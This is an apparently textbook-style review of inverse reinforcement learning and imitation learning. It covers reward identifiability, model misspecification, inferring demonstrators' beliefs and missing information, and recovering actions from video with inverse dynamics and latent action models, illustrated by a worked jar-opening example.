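A reward that depends only on the state cannot represent the time and trouble that many actions take, such as running the tap, whatever state the lid is in. Rawat and Rust note that rewards in economic applications rarely depend only on the state. In their study of serial fiction, Lee and colleagues instead set a reader's payoff to zero from the point of quitting the series, and this known value determines the other payoffs.

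### Watching the same goal under different dynamics

If several rewards fit the behaviour seen under one set of dynamics, observing behaviour under a second set can rule some of them out. Suppose the learner also watches a person who has the same goal but owns a rubber grip. Any reward it accepts must now fit the behaviour in both kitchens. The reward in the middle column of the table fails because it predicts heating, whereas this person only twists.

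However, one family of wrong rewards is still possible. For example, one such reward adds 4.5 to the true reward for heating a cold lid and subtracts 5 for any action that ends with the lid no longer warm. This is shaping with a potential of 5 on warm lids, and it fits both people because heating has the same effect in both kitchens. Behaviour in a third kitchen, with a grip and a cold tap, rules it out, because someone with that reward would run the cold tap over and over, and the real person does not. Once the learner knows how people choose in every state of all three kitchens, only an added constant remains undetermined.

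*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives the condition under which this works for two environments. It assumes two agents who follow the soft policy of the previous section and share a reward, but face different dynamics or discount the future differently. The pair of environments must be *value-distinguishing*, which roughly means that the only reward change that counts as shaping in both is adding a constant. Then either exactly one reward fits both agents, up to a constant, or none does. If none does, some assumption about the agents is false.

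Earlier work finds that two environments are typically enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues, in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), extend the analysis to three experts and to two experts who differ only in how heavily they discount the future. According to Rawat and Rust, the paper also shows that a reward can transfer reliably even if the learner hasn't fully identified it, provided the experts' transition matrices are linearly independent.

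The learner has to know the dynamics in each environment, which is a problem when a tool is unfamiliar. Watching a person use a grip helps only if the learner already knows what the grip does.

### Separating goals from irrationality

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and the *planner* p is the process, including any biases and mistakes, that turns a reward function into a policy. The learner sees only the policy, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

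Without further assumptions this is hopeless. For any policy and any reward whatsoever, some planner turns that reward into that policy. For the woman at the tap, all of the following pairs predict every movement correctly:

- She wants the jar open and plans well.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces these actions regardless of the reward.
- She enjoys heating cold lids and twisting warm ones, and never looks beyond the next step.
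- She hates open jars, and plans so perversely that she always does what she likes least.

A learner that misjudges the goal could do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever policy the learner adopts, some reward compatible with the observed behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Observing behaviour in more environments may not help either, because a planner can be perverse in all of them.

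Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the realistic one, even though a perfectly perverse planner sounds complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The woman who wants nothing is close to this minimum, since her description consists of the policy plus a few instructions. So is the woman who enjoys each step. A realistic account has to contain more, because it includes human desires and a catalogue of human biases. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward turns that account into its opposite and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

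This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and one can invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the result holds for any reasonable language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Still, the minus-sign argument is hard to avoid by changing the language, since any ordinary language can negate a number in very little code.

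Determining a person's goal requires an assumption about people that observation alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*. Examples include the claim that people are roughly rational, a list of specific biases such as impatience or short-sighted planning, and a set of cases in which somebody has told the learner what the person wanted. People evidently share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. A more ambitious idea is to treat human biases as sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited computing power. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes human goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they say is certainly false.

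Every method in the previous section already relies on the normative assumption that the demonstrator is optimal or noisily optimal. These methods can still give the right answer despite the theorem, but their answers are only as reliable as that assumption.

### Which errors do harm

Nobody's behaviour follows the Boltzmann rule exactly, so it matters how wrong the assumption can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for the three standard models. They assume finitely many states and actions, unlimited data, and behaviour that is possible under the learner's model. They judge the inferred reward by whether it has the same best policies as the true one and, separately, by whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

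| What the learner assumes | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None, and the ranking is not guaranteed even without errors |
| Boltzmann-rational choice | Any, as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong α only |
| Maximum causal entropy | A class with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy only |

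The Boltzmann row is encouraging because it means a learner can be quite wrong about the pattern of a person's mistakes and still find out what would be best for them, provided that their most frequent choice in each state is the right one. This condition fails if the person usually makes the same mistake in a given state. It often fails, too, if they act on a false belief or on information the learner lacks.

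Inverse reinforcement learning is less tolerant of errors about the world. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong discount factor removes the guarantee for all three models, unless actions make no difference to what happens next. Wrong dynamics remove it too. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that even a slight error may not lead to a similar reward, though in 2023 they had thought it presumably would.

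They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. However small the error in the learner's assumed discount factor or dynamics, some true reward and some inferred reward fit the same behaviour but lie at least 0.5 apart, which they describe as nearly unrelated. This holds when the learner's model is unaffected by reward changes that make no difference to behaviour, as is true of all three standard models.

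In the jar example, a small error about how often an action works can greatly change its expected reward. Suppose a learner believes that twisting a warm lid opens it 80 per cent of the time. It can add 1,000 to the reward whenever the lid opens and subtract 4,000 whenever it sticks. Under that belief the average effect is 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 4,000 = 0, so the learner's predictions do not change and the behaviour gives no evidence against the addition. If the true figure is 79 per cent, the average is −50 for every twist. This outweighs the 10 that an open jar is worth, so the inferred reward now favours leaving the lid alone.

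A slightly wrong discount factor can cause the same problem. If a learner assumes 0.91 when the true value is 0.9, it can put a potential of 1,000 on warm lids without changing its predictions. At the true discount factor, the potential no longer cancels, which leaves a reward of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 each time a lid becomes warm. The best policy is then to keep warming the lid and letting it cool forever. Discount factors are also hard to estimate in practice, and Skalse and Abate note that published estimates for people cover a fairly wide range.

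A further proof concerns small errors in the observed policy, such as those from a finite sample. If the learner's model is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the reward only slightly changes the behaviour, and the learner considers a broad enough set of rewards, no degree of accuracy in the policy guarantees a distance below 1. One reason is that weak preferences barely affect behaviour. At α = 1, a person who values one action 0.01 more than another picks it 50.25 per cent of the time, and a person with the opposite preference picks it 49.75 per cent of the time, so a small sampling error can make one preference look like the other.

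These are worst cases, and a learner whose prior favours modest rewards would give little weight to the extreme rewards in the two jar examples. In the previous section, even a learner that badly underestimated the effect of heat favoured the right goal, because it was comparing only two goals. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate rewards may avoid some of these problems, but the restricted set has to include the true reward, and ensuring that is not straightforward. They conclude that people should be cautious when using IRL to learn someone's preferences, and should examine the inferred rewards or combine them with other evidence.

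### Keeping every reward that fits

A learner can also keep the whole *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour would be optimal, instead of choosing a single reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to several demonstrators, none of whom does the task perfectly. The learner is given a number ε for each demonstrator, an upper limit on how far her performance falls short of the best possible. It keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within her own limit.

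Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to her ε, on actions that nobody else has tried. Kim and colleagues also prove two results about recovering the rewards that make the truly best policy optimal. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to that policy. The second requires only that the demonstrators vary enough for each seriously wrong reward to conflict with at least one demonstrator's limit, even if none of them is near-expert.

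They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward, where 0 is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum-entropy method it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and most of them did not know most of the shortcuts.

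In a second test, a small language model learned from five demonstrators, who each understood one arithmetic tool, to score chains of tool calls. With all five demonstrators, it ranked the correct chain above a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

The method depends on the limits ε, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, each limit is a normative assumption, because it is a claim about how irrational a person is. The method also doesn't remove the oldest ambiguity, since a reward that is equal everywhere passes every test. To avoid selecting that reward, they look for the one that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be bad.

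### When only the behaviour matters

This ambiguity need not matter for a robot that has to open the same kind of jar in the same kitchen. The robot would open the jar with any of the three rewards in the first table, so its owner would have no reason to care which one it had learned. Skalse and Abate likewise say that in imitation, the reward is a means of producing good behaviour and does not have to match what the demonstrator wanted.

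If the learner's model is correct and assumes Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy choice, the learner also ranks all policies correctly, including those no one demonstrated. The ranking is correct from any starting state, so the robot can cope with a jar that is already warm. It may not be correct if the dynamics or the discount factor change.

Some predictions are still reliable when several rewards fit the record. Rawat and Rust cite work from 2021 and 2026 showing that certain questions about a changed environment have the same answer under every reward that fits. An economist who wants to know how people would respond to a new tax may be able to establish in advance that this is such a question, and can then make the prediction without learning which reward is the true one.

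## When the demonstrator knows or believes something the learner does not

A learner can model the physics correctly and still infer the wrong goal. Suppose heat has no effect on one lid, but the woman at the tap believes that it does. She heats the lid and twists it, and the jar stays shut. A learner that correctly models this lid calculates that someone who wanted the jar open had no reason to heat it. Its numbers are the same as the uninformed learner's in the earlier worked example, so it assigns a probability of only 0.35 to "open the jar". A learner that uses the woman's false belief, that heating raises the chance of opening from 0.2 to 0.8, assigns 0.69.

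People choose actions according to what they expect those actions to do, so an IRL calculation should use the dynamics the demonstrator believes in. Most methods assume that these match the real dynamics. Steinhardt and Evans give everyday cases where they don't. Someone walks to a café that has already closed, and a learner that assumes she knew the opening hours infers that she wanted a walk. Someone else takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. He may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

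### Recovering what a person believes

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), the learner first watches a person attempt tasks with known rewards and searches for the dynamics under which the person's actions would have made sense. It then uses those dynamics to interpret the person's actions when their goal is unknown.

Ordinary methods for learning dynamics can't do this, because they fit a model to what happened after each action. What the person expected to happen shows only in her choices. Write T(s′ | s, a) for the probability she assigns to each next state. Every task i has its own known reward Rᵢ and its own soft values Qᵢ and Vᵢ, but all the tasks share the same T. The quantity

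δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σ T(s′ | s, a) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + β Vᵢ(s′)]

is zero everywhere if Qᵢ contains the correct values for someone who believes T. The method then solves

minimise −Σᵢ Σ log πᵢ(a | s), subject to δᵢ(s, a) = 0 for every task, state and action

where the inner sum runs over the recorded choices and πᵢ is the soft policy that follows from Qᵢ. Minimising the sum makes the person's choices as probable as possible, and the constraint admits only values that follow from a single set of beliefs. In practice, Reddy and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty on the square of δᵢ.

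The rewards have to be known because a strong desire and a high expectation can produce the same behaviour. In the jar example, the woman's choices depend on the value of twisting a heated lid, which is 8, and the value of twisting a cold one, which is 2. Several combinations give those values:

| Value of an open jar | Believed chance of opening a heated lid | Believed chance of opening a cold lid |
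|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

All three rows give the same probability for every choice, so no number of demonstrations can tell the learner which is correct. If the learner knows an open jar is worth 10 to her, only the first row fits. Reddy and colleagues say their method could in principle work without known rewards, but that in practice the correct beliefs are then usually too difficult to learn.

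A single known task isn't enough to identify the person's beliefs either, because the learner could explain her behaviour by supposing that she expects every action to take her straight to the target. This explanation fails once she heads for several different targets, because one set of beliefs has to account for all her routes. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the possible beliefs by assuming that she expects each button to do what some button really does, as if she had mixed up the controls.

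They tested this on a seven-by-seven grid with simulated users whose controls were scrambled, so that the left button might move them down. The recovered beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. The extra restriction helped when the confusion was the same everywhere on the grid, but had mixed effects when it varied from place to place. In a second simulation, the user steered a point without allowing for inertia, and so tended to swing back and forth around the target or miss it. The method correctly recovered the user's mistaken belief that the keys controlled the point's velocity directly, with no motion carrying over from one step to the next.

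The recovered beliefs also allowed maximum-causal-entropy IRL to learn accurate rewards for users whose controls were scrambled. The algorithm failed to learn these rewards when it assumed that the users understood the controls.

### A study with a landing game

Reddy and colleagues then studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a craft down between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a task with known rewards. The learner considered 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters, such as engine power and game speed, as candidates for what the players believed. The players' choices made most sense in a game slower than the real one. They played as if they underestimated gravity, and often crashed.

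The learner used these beliefs to help the players. When a player pressed a key, it inferred where she expected the craft to go, then chose the action that would actually bring it closest to that point. This did not require information about where she was trying to land.

Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in an order that varied between people. With help, they landed successfully significantly more often (F(1, 11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed significantly less often (F(1, 11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" was 5.25 on a seven-point scale with help, compared with 2.75 without. They also took 84 actions a minute instead of 18, which helped them keep the craft steady, and the craft's average speed was 30 per cent lower.

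This is good evidence that the help worked, but weaker evidence that the players held those beliefs. A slower craft is probably easier to land whatever the player believes, and the study did not compare the help with simply slowing the craft down. Reddy and colleagues also raise the possibility that people know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because the full calculation is too demanding. The method also assumes that beliefs stay the same, which is more plausible for a practised player than for a beginner. Its models of belief were small, with at most seven parameters in the continuous tasks, and larger ones would need better restrictions.

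In professional sport, the rewards are known without an experiment. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which economists assumed that a tennis server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With that reward and some restrictions on the form of the servers' beliefs, the economists could infer from the serves how each server thought the direction of a serve affected the chances of winning.

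### Estimating rewards and dynamics together

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) addresses a different problem, in which the learner doesn't know the real dynamics and has only expert demonstrations to learn them from. Experts avoid bad situations, so their demonstrations show little of what happens there, as with the cold lids that nobody twisted.

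But the avoidance is itself evidence. If people who want open jars always heat the lid first, twisting a cold lid probably doesn't work very well. To use this evidence, Herman and colleagues choose the reward and the dynamics together so as to maximise

Σ log π(a | s) + Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

The first sum measures how well the model explains the expert's choices, which depend on the dynamics the expert believes in. The second measures how well it explains the outcomes of those choices, which depend on the real dynamics. The formulation allows the believed and real dynamics to differ, but the experiments set them equal.

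Economists call this assumption *rational expectations*, and Rawat and Rust describe it as strong. If the woman's beliefs are correct, it settles the choice among the three rows of the table above. If heated lids open eight times in ten, for example, only the first row can be right. But if she is mistaken about the lid, the learner wrongly assumes that she knows how it really behaves, which leads to the error at the start of this section.

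Herman and colleagues tested joint estimation on a simulated navigation task based on satellite images. The agent could take a shortcut through forest, where a move succeeded 30 per cent of the time, or a longer route over open ground, where it succeeded 80 per cent of the time. They compared their method with two others that estimated the dynamics from the observed moves and then kept that estimate fixed. Joint estimation recovered both the dynamics and the expert's policy more accurately, especially from few demonstrations, and did better when they transferred the results to a second map. The simulated expert knew the true dynamics, so the experiment didn't test how well the method works when the expert is mistaken about them.

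When the demonstrator's beliefs can be wrong, the learner faces the trade-off in the table. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how this happens during training. A method that jointly estimates the reward and the expert's believed dynamics makes the expert's actions look better than the alternatives by both raising their reward and changing the believed dynamics so that those actions lead to better states. Without some restriction on the reward and dynamics, the method cannot distinguish a truly high reward from falsely optimistic dynamics.

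Reddy and colleagues adapted Herman and colleagues' method to learn rewards and beliefs at once from users with scrambled controls. The adapted method did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, from tasks with known rewards. Reddy and colleagues relate this result to Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from her irrationality.

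### Putting off a task

People can also be mistaken about their own future behaviour. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work gives her a reward of −1, and finishing gives her a reward of R, less a tiny amount for each day of delay. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last possible day.

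One explanation is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of something falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. A common version divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + t. Suppose finishing is worth 2.5 to Alice and the reward arrives the day after she does the work. Ignoring the tiny penalty for delay, working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she decides to do it tomorrow. The next day the calculation is the same, so she puts it off again. On the last day the alternative is to get nothing, so she does the work. She cared about the paper all along, but on each of the first seven days she wrongly expected to write it the next day.

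Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian IRL on Alice's choices with two models. One assumed that she acts optimally apart from some random noise. After she had waited six days, this model assigned a very high probability to R, the value she placed on the paper, being less than the cost of the work. When she finally did the work, the estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started, because the model now attributed the whole nine-day sequence to noise.

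The other model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting but did not assume it, and it never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. Steinhardt and Evans note that a longer deadline would widen the gap between the models. If the recording ended on day six, the first model's conclusion would still be wrong. The second model did better because its designers had anticipated the right bias, and it might not handle one they had left out.

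### Facts missing from the record

A demonstrator's correct choices can look like mistakes when the dataset omits something the demonstrator knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where patients with low blood pressure need Treatment A and patients with high blood pressure need Treatment B. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, and the doctors always choose correctly. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, standard IRL may infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes. But the data would look the same if the doctors made no mistakes and were acting on information missing from the dataset. Which explanation is more plausible depends on whether one trusts the data or the doctors more, and Benac and colleagues trust the doctors.

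The economists' version of the soft policy allows for factors the observer cannot see, but it normally treats them as random noise drawn anew at each step. Rawat and Rust call this a restrictive assumption made for ease of computation. It does not fit a factor such as a patient's condition, which can affect every decision during her stay.

Benac and colleagues' method, *minimum-perturbation IRL*, measures how much the reward would have to vary between episodes for the recorded actions to look near-optimal. The reward in episode n is

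r(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) zₙ(k, a)

Here x is what the record contains, such as the patient's heart rate, and r is a reward shared by all episodes. The points μₖ are spread over the range of possible observations, and κ is a bell-shaped weight that is largest near μₖ. The number zₙ(k, a) is the amount added to the reward for action a near μₖ, in episode n only. The sum of the absolute values of these numbers, averaged over all episodes, measures how much information may be missing. Each zₙ counts once per episode, even if the missing fact affects ten decisions.

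In the first phase of training, the learner sets all the adjustments to zero and fits the shared reward, as in standard IRL. In the hospital example, this reward would favour B. In the second phase, the learner freezes the shared reward and fits the adjustments, with a penalty on their size. Another penalty keeps the policy without adjustments close to what it was after the first phase, so any improvement must come from the adjustments. For a patient who received A, the learner would add a bonus for A. A patient who received B would need a smaller adjustment, because the shared reward already favours B.

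Benac and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, a cancer simulator with monthly decisions about chemotherapy, and records of 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. In the intensive-care data, clinicians gave fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both, or neither. The table gives the percentage of expert actions that each method matched. For navigation, the figure covers only the places where the hidden facts affect the right choice.

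| Task | What the learner could see | Standard IRL | With adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns, one hidden fact | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns, two hidden facts | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | All but one tissue measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
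| Cancer | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The size of the adjustments reflects how much relevant information the learner is missing. In the navigation tasks, adding a second turn barely changed the size when the same hidden fact determined both turns, but adding a second hidden fact more than doubled it. In the intensive-care data, adding measurements that were only weakly informative about treatment hardly changed the size, while adding all the recorded measurements cut it by more than half. The adjustments can also show where information is missing. When the cancer learner saw only the time, large adjustments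 appeared around months 3, 9 and 22, where standard IRL had made many errors.

The method cannot identify the missing fact, since a bonus for Treatment A could reflect low blood pressure, an allergy to Treatment B or the patient's own wishes. It also assumes that the experts are near-optimal, so it treats a doctor's real mistake as a sign of missing information.

The accuracy figures also need care, because the learner fits each adjustment to the same decisions that it then explains. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that large enough adjustments could encode an entire sequence of actions. The 89.4 per cent for intensive care is therefore a measure of fit. It doesn't show how well the method would predict a new patient's treatment, because the learner can't fit her adjustments until doctors have treated her. Benac and colleagues suggest using the measure to decide whether a dataset is complete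 enough for purposes such as evaluating treatment policies, or whether to collect better data first.

### When copying still works

A learner that only wants to imitate the doctors may not need the missing fact. According to Benac and colleagues, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim worked out in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2020) when imitation is still possible despite missing variables. A *confounder* is a common cause of the action and the outcome. Two small causal graphs, in which an arrow means "affects", illustrate the difference it makes:

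- **Copying works:** drug shortage → treatment → recovery
- **Copying fails:** blood pressure → treatment → recovery, and also blood pressure → recovery

In the first graph, suppose doctors prefer B but a shortage forces them to use A for a quarter of their patients. Treatment A cures 60 per cent of patients and B cures 80 per cent, whoever receives them, so the doctors cure 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 80 = 75 per cent. A learner that knows nothing about the shortage will also cure 75 per cent if it gives A to a random quarter of patients and B to the rest. The shortage affects recovery only through the treatment, so it doesn't matter which patients get which treatment.

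The second graph represents the blood-pressure example. Suppose that patients recover only if they get the right treatment, and that the doctors cure everyone. A learner that cannot see blood pressure and copies the doctors' proportions gives the right treatment to 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5 per cent of patients. Giving everyone B would cure 75 per cent, but no policy that ignores blood pressure can match the doctors. The problem cannot be detected from the records, because every patient in them recovered, whichever treatment they had.

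A confounder is harmless if the learner can see everything the doctors relied on. Suppose the doctors never measured blood pressure themselves but followed a nurse's note, which is in the dataset. Blood pressure still affects both treatment and recovery, but it affects treatment only through the note. A learner that copies how the doctors responded to each kind of note will cure as many patients as they did, even without blood-pressure readings.

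## Recovering missing actions from video

The earlier examples included the demonstrator's action at each step, but most video does not. A recording of a computer game shows the screen but not which keys were pressed, and a recording of a drive shows the road but not the pressure on the pedals. Behavioural cloning and the IRL methods above both need those actions, so a learner that has only video must first work out what they were.

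### Reading an action from its effect

An *inverse dynamics model* estimates the action from the states before and after it, p(a | s, s′). For example, if a car points north in one frame and slightly east of north in the next, the driver probably steered right. An ordinary dynamics model, p(s′ | s, a), instead predicts the next state from the current state and action.

In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018), the learner trains its inverse model before it receives any demonstrations. It acts in its own environment and uses the recorded states, actions and next states as training data. It then uses the model to fill in the most likely action between each pair of consecutive states in the demonstrations, and applies behavioural cloning to the completed record. The method was inspired by how people bring long experience of their own bodies to any new task, so the inverse model takes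 as input only the part of the state that describes the agent, such as its joint angles.

A simpler use of an inverse model is to run it over a single video and replay the actions it infers. Behavioural cloning from observation instead learns a general policy from many demonstrations, as the survey *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) notes.

The guesses depend on whose behaviour the inverse model was trained on. By Bayes' rule,

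p(a | s, s′) ∝ p(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s)

where π is the policy that produced the training data. Take the jar again, with a record that shows only the lid. A cold lid is shut in one frame and still shut in the next. Either the person twisted it and failed, which happens 80 per cent of the time, or she did nothing. A learner that twisted and waited equally often during its own practice assigns a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 1) = 0.44 to the twist. If the demonstrator in fact twists nine times out of ten, the right answer is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.10) = 0.88.

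BCO(α), an iterated version of the method, should reduce this kind of error. According to *Imitating Unknown Policies via Exploration* (2020), it alternates between the two models. The learner starts with data from random actions, trains a policy, uses data from that policy to update the inverse model, and then retrains the policy on the new labels. Random practice is also weak because a robot that moves its arm at random in a kitchen will hardly ever unscrew anything.

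In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) instead trained an inverse model on a small amount of human Minecraft play with recorded keyboard and mouse actions. They used the model to label the actions in a huge collection of online videos, then trained a policy on those videos by behavioral cloning. The policy could do some tasks without further training. After fine-tuning, it could do tasks that reinforcement learning from scratch could not learn.

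A small labelled set is enough partly because the inverse model's task is easier than the policy's. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) notes that an inverse model can use frames from after the action, which a policy never has. If those frames show the inventory opening, the inverse model only has to identify which key opens it, whereas a policy has to predict that the player is about to open it.

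### Codes for actions without names

Much human video has no comparable footage with action labels, because nobody records the commands that move a hand. *Latent action models* do most of their learning without labels. *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) builds on the fact that a learner can form a first guess at the policy without knowing the actions. It can sort the changes that follow a given state into a few kinds, give each kind a code, and learn which code the demonstrator tends to choose. The learner then uses a few trials in the environment to find which of its own actions corresponds to each code.

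Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026) write in *Segment to Focus* that this early method scaled poorly, and that Schmidt and Jiang's later system, LAPO, overcame the problem by training two networks together. Many later models follow LAPO's three-stage procedure.

The first stage learns the codes. An encoder f looks at a frame o and the next frame o′ and produces a code z, which is the latent action. A predictor g gets the first frame and the code, and has to produce the second frame:

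z = f(o, o′)

ô′ = g(o, z)

L = E[ ‖o′ − ô′‖² ]

The loss L is the squared difference between the real and predicted second frames, averaged over all frame pairs in the video collection. The encoder is an inverse dynamics model and the predictor is a forward dynamics model, but neither receives real actions. Since the predictor already has the first frame, the code only needs to contain what changed.

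The code also has to be small, or the encoder could pack the whole second frame into it for the predictor to unpack. Some designers make the encoder choose from a short list of codes, while others limit the code to a few numbers. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions*, cite growing evidence that the short list does harm and that limiting the code to a few numbers is enough. *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (2026), which builds both networks from a video-generating model, combines a small code with a penalty on the information it carries.

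In the second stage, the encoder assigns a code to every pair of frames, and a policy learns by behavioural cloning to predict the code from the current frame alone. In the third stage, a small decoder learns to turn codes into real actions from a few labelled trajectories. At run time, the policy predicts a code from the current frame, and the decoder converts it into a motor command.

Suppose one code represents "the hand turns anticlockwise". A few labelled examples can link that code to a rotation of the robot's wrist, and the robot can then use what the policy learned about when people turn their hands that way. This can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Nikulin and colleagues, for example, used 5,000 unlabelled trajectories for each task and at most 16 labelled ones.

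### When the background gets into the code

The loss does not distinguish the demonstrator's actions from other changes in the picture. For example, a video might show only a hand that moves 1 unit left or right at each step and a curtain that independently blows 3 units left or right, and the code might have only two possible values. If the code records the hand, the best guess for the curtain is that it stays put, which gives a squared error of 9. Recording the curtain instead reduces the error to 1, so training produces a code for the curtain.

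A larger code could represent both the hand's movement and the curtain's, and the decoder could then extract the hand's movement from it. But the second-stage policy would have to predict the whole code from the current frame, including which way the curtain will blow next.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, analyse the problem by treating each frame as a function h of two things, the agent's state s and everything else in the scene, ξ. The change between two frames then has two parts:

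o′ − o = [h(s′, ξ) − h(s, ξ)] + [h(s′, ξ′) − h(s′, ξ)]

The first bracket is the effect of the action with the surroundings held fixed, and the second is the effect of the surroundings with the agent held fixed. The predictor is given the first frame, which shows ξ, but the new surroundings ξ′ appear only in the second frame, so anything it gets right about ξ′ must have come through the code.

They prove this for models in which both networks are linear:

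z = Co + Do′

ô′ = Ao + Bz

The code of the best possible model must depend on ξ′. The code can affect the prediction only in the directions that the matrix B can reach, so errors in other directions are the same whatever the code contains. If the code ignored ξ′, the prediction in the reachable directions would stay the same while the real frame varied with ξ′, so some error would remain. Setting D to the pseudo-inverse B⁺ and C to −B⁺A gives a lower loss by removing all the error in those directions, because Bz then equals the part of o′ − Ao that lies in them. The proof assumes that the surroundings vary in every direction of the image space, which is plausible for large collections of ordinary video.

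To see whether a real, nonlinear model behaves like this, Lee and colleagues ran a swap test on LAPA, a latent action model for robots. They used robot footage and an altered copy in which software had replaced the robot with one of a different design making the same movement. In this test, the robot's appearance stands in for the surroundings. They gave the encoder the first frame of the original and the second frame of the altered copy, then gave the predictor the original first frame and the resulting code. If the code contained only the movement, the prediction should show the original robot in its new position.

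Instead, the prediction resembled the altered frame. Lee and colleagues measured the match in decibels, where a fall of 10 means ten times the squared error. The match with the true next frame was 7.3 dB worse than in ordinary prediction on the original footage, or about 5.4 times the error. The match with the altered frame was only 1.9 dB worse than in ordinary prediction on the altered footage, or about 1.5 times the error. Some loss was likely, since the model did 1.4 dB worse on altered footage even without a swap.

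This is strong evidence that the code can carry the appearance of the second frame, but weaker evidence about how much appearance the code carries in ordinary use, because most footage contains much smaller changes between frames than a change in the robot's design.

*ShadowDancer* (2026) passed a similar test with a different design. It gives the predictor a separate source of information about appearance, so training is less likely to put that information in the code. In four of its five families of test examples, replacing the code spoiled the prediction, while blurring the appearance source made hardly any difference.

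### Telling the learner which changes matter

Nikulin and colleagues showed that the problem comes from clutter in the frame the model has to predict. They rendered simulated robot-arm tasks twice, once with videos playing in the background and once without. The networks received the cluttered frames as input but had to predict the clean version of the next frame. This restored the quality of the codes and the final success rate to the level of training without clutter. Real footage has no clean version, so practical methods have to approximate one or get the missing information some other way.

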